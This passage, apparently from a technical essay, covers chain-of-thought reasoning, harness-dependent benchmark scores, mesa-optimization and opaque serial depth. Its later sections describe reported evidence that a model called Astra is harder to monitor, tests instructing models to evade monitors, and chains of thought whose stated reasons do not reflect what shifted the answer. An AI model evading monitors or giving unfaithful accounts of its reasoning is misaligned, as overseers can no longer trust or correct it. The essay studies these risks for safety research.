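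Comparing scores from different machines is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. Astra's lead on that harness is still about 55 points, compared with 92 in the repeated comparison.

To compare two sets of weights, we have to keep the machine and the tasks fixed, whereas products should each run on the machine their provider built for them. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result with separate labels. Each has a problem, because a common harness may suit one model better than another, and results from a provider's own harness reflect its software engineering as well as its training. For example, a harness containing a game-solving program would get a high score with almost any weights.

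On the Standard harness, Astra scored lower with low effort than with none. A larger budget can lower a particular program's score, and that seems to have happened here, although chance may explain part of the drop.

Higher effort also made the whole test cheaper in most cases. On the Standard harness, the maximum setting cost about half as much as "none". This is probably because a model that thinks longer before each move needs fewer moves, and the total cost depends on the number of turns as well as the tokens per turn. Penalizing the length of each chain could therefore raise the total cost.

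### Restating, checking and backtracking

A long chain of thought can look badly written. The model may repeat the question, do the same sum twice, or follow an idea for a page and then drop it. An editor would cut these passages from an essay, but if they are steps in a computation, we should judge them by whether they improve the model's results enough to justify the extra computation they take.

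Restating can make up for missing memory. The official harness was deleting Sol's reasoning, so Sol had to work out the rules of the game again before each move. This repetition was useful then, but most of it became unnecessary once Sol could keep its earlier reasoning. Whether a passage is wasteful can therefore depend on the software around the model. Repetition can also make a chain of thought easier for the model to read back, as Kraus and colleagues' signpost tokens do.

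The value of checking is easiest to see in an example. Program S uses 100 tokens to multiply 100 elements of A5 and is right with probability 0.905. Suppose it does the whole multiplication twice and, if the results differ, does it a third time and takes the majority. If its mistakes are independent, its accuracy rises to about 0.975, and it writes 218 tokens on average. Let A_1 and T_1 be the accuracy and average number of tokens with checking, and A_0 and T_0 the same without it. At a price of c per token, the net value of checking is

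(A_1 − A_0) − c · (T_1 − T_0)

With c = 0.0001 this is about 0.058, so S should check its first result. With c = 0.001 it is about −0.048, so S should give that result without checking. The second run agrees with the first in about 82% of cases. In those cases, a reader of the chain sees 100 tokens that didn't change the result, even when checking is the better policy.

Backtracking is similar. Suppose a Sudoku solver tries a digit, reaches a contradiction and removes the digit. The finished grid shows none of this, but the solver could not have known beforehand that the digit was wrong, and the failed attempt ruled it out.

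The same formula suggests a way to separate useful steps from waste in a real model. Experimenters can find the points where the model is about to begin a check and let it continue at a random half of them. At the others, they can resample the next sentence until it isn't a check, then let the model finish. The differences in accuracy and total tokens between the two groups give the value of checking for any chosen weighting of tokens against accuracy. The totals have to include every token up to the answer, because a model prevented from checking now may check later, and the averages have to include the checks that found nothing.

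Deleting passages from a finished chain of thought would not show whether the model needed them to reach its result. A finished chain usually states that result, so the steps that led to it may seem dispensable.

Even a good experiment of this kind can show only what the steps do for the existing weights. Another program on the same machine might not need them, just as some small transformers did addition in Z60 without the chain that others relied on. To test this, one could train the same architecture with a penalty on those steps and check whether accuracy drops. Without that comparison, showing that a step is useful doesn't show that a bounded-optimal program would include it.

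### When does training favour search?

Backtracking is one sign of search, in which a program generates options, evaluates them and chooses the best. Reasoning tokens support this because the model can write down an option, evaluate it in later passes, and use the result to choose what to try next. A single pass can compare many options at once, as the filler-token models did with pairs of strings, but it has few steps in which one comparison can guide the next.

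Planning is one example of this limit. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a 1987 result on Markov decision processes. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve the general planning problem for these processes, even though an ordinary algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. A network would therefore struggle to do much planning in one pass, but it could still use heuristics, which are rules that pick a good action directly in familiar situations.

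*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) addresses the separate question of which conditions make training more likely to produce a search procedure. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer. The definition depends on what happens inside the system, so good results are not enough. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything.

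Their central argument is about where to do the work of finding good behaviour. They measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the tasks fall into N types that each need a completely different policy. A program that supplies x bits of search while it runs takes f(x) bits of training to build, and the rest of the training goes into heuristics, divided among the N types. The program that training favours then maximises

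(P − f(x))/N + x

As an illustration, suppose P = 10,000 and f(x) = 100x. With 50 types of task, the expression is 200 − x, so the best program does no search. With 1,000 types, it is 10 + 0.9x, so the best program searches as much as it can. Search is more useful when there are more types because heuristics have to cover every type in advance, while a search deals only with the current task.

Hubinger and colleagues note that x has an upper limit because a program has limited computing power when it runs, and the machine sets that limit. In the example with 1,000 types, the best program gets 11.8 bits per task if M_0 allows at most 2 bits of search, and 19 if M_T allows 10. In this simple model, a longer serial computation increases the amount of search the best program does once tasks are varied enough for search to help, but it doesn't change how varied they must be.

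Other conditions in the paper also favour learned search. A limit on running time favours heuristics that training has worked out beforehand, but a program that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish its computations. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect this kind of memory to make learned search more likely. They had recurrent networks in mind, but reasoning tokens also let a model save intermediate results and use them later. Training also tends to favour simple programs, and a short procedure that finds a path through any maze can be simpler than a list of every turn in one complicated maze.

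Search faces two obstacles even on M_T. First, penalizing token use brings back the time penalty, which can quickly become severe. If judging a plan takes 250 tokens, a budget of 250,000 tokens covers 1,000 plans, which yields just under 10 bits, and each further bit requires twice as many plans. A search that discards whole groups of plans at once does better but is harder to learn. Second, gradient descent improves a program in small steps, and half of a search procedure may bring no benefit. Pretraining may reduce this problem, since people often write down options and rule them out one by one.

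Astra's behaviour on ARC-AGI-3 fits this account. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes contained rules for how objects interact and ordered lists of moves in a compact notation that the model had made up for each game. When a third harness let it run code, Astra wrote its own search algorithms and planners. For one maze game, it started with a program for navigation, added others for combat and for moving patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened.

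In that last case the search ran in the interpreter. The weights only had to produce a program that searches, which may be much easier than doing the search. Whether the system is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense then depends on whether it includes the interpreter. A chain that reads like a search is also weaker evidence of search than it seems, because the model may have chosen before listing the alternatives. One could test this by changing the recorded verdict on one option and checking whether the final choice changes.

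Search matters for safety because the objective inside the program may differ from the one that training rewarded. An agent that trains in mazes where every door is red may learn to look for red things, and later ignore a blue door. But when a model searches for winning moves in a puzzle, the objective comes from the game, so the search alone is not evidence of a lasting goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* is also theoretical and deliberately gives reasons instead of examples, and its expression for x leaves out much of what happens in real training.

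### A necessary chain can be unreadable

Erasing the chain sharply lowers accuracy on many tasks, but a chain can be necessary without being readable, as the private code for A5 illustrates. The theorems require serial work to go through the text only when one pass cannot do it, and they do not restrict the language it is written in.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much serial computation a model can do without writing it in the text. They represent the whole computation as a circuit whose gates take at most two numbers each, and mark the points a person can read, such as the prompt and the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Adding n numbers contributes about log₂ n steps to a path, because the circuit adds them in pairs.

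Nobody can check every possible circuit, so in practice the measure gives upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models the bounds run from 4,490 with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 with 27 billion. For the smallest the formula is

4370 + 8 · log₂ T

where T is here the length of the text, so doubling the text adds only 8 steps. Writing a thousand reasoning tokens leaves the depth almost unchanged, since each token is a marked point. If the largest model passed a thousand hidden vectors back to itself instead, and nobody could read them, the bound would rise to about 11.7 million. Latent reasoning can thus remove the need to write the steps down, while the amount of serial work stays the same.

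The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of tokens all at once and revises it over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds that the model's bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate rounds are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific but fairly permissive rule. A point counts as readable if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, if nobody has since added outputs of another kind, and if nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, the depth is then roughly

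L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. A network with 100 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a text of 262,144 tokens comes to 8,700. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Since the two groups allow different gates, their figures are not directly comparable.

Developers can apply this rule before they train a model, but it ignores what training does to the text. If reinforcement learning turns the chain into gibberish, the tokens still count as readable. The private code for A5 would also count as readable if it developed through ordinary training. Opaque depth therefore limits how long a serial computation can run without writing anything, but does not ensure that the writing is clear or true. Even a clear token shows only part of the state at one moment, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that this is far from an explanation of the algorithm.

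GPT-6 Astra shows how readability can decline while a model still writes in words. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the tests behind this finding included instructions to evade monitors. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes other tests without such instructions, in which another model read Astra's chain of thought and answered questions about what it had done. This monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol for most chain lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter and less informative chains, and more often wrote none.

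Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote longer chains, but in some tests it did not. On one set of health questions, a change the testers made to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while the reasons in its chain looked independent of that change. Erasure experiments cannot detect this kind of unfaithfulness.

OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought, including some that require an immediate number as the answer. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of such tasks, measured by how long a person would take, may have grown about tenfold. But when a task did require reasoning, Astra did not seem able to hide that reasoning inside unrelated text. Both findings fit the theory. As the model can do more tasks in one pass, fewer tasks require it to write anything, and an outcome reward does not encourage it to write for a reader's benefit.

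Sheffield and colleagues call the cause of the change unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this is compatible with a two- or threefold increase in depth over OpenAI's previous models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4.

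A factor of two can matter in practice, even though it doesn't change the complexity class. In He, Fan and colleagues' small transformers, one pass could track more than three times as many elements with eight layers as with four. Several experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take looping much further.

A developer who wants readable chains of thought can reward readable text or restrict the architecture. Rewarding readable text turns the tokens into actions, chosen for their effect on the reward. The best program may then write whatever gets a high score while doing the actual computation in its layers, wherever one forward pass is enough. Sheffield and colleagues therefore advise caution about training on the chain. Limiting the architecture's opaque depth avoids this incentive and still forces long serial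 computations through the text, but it rules out architectures that might reach the same answers with fewer written tokens.
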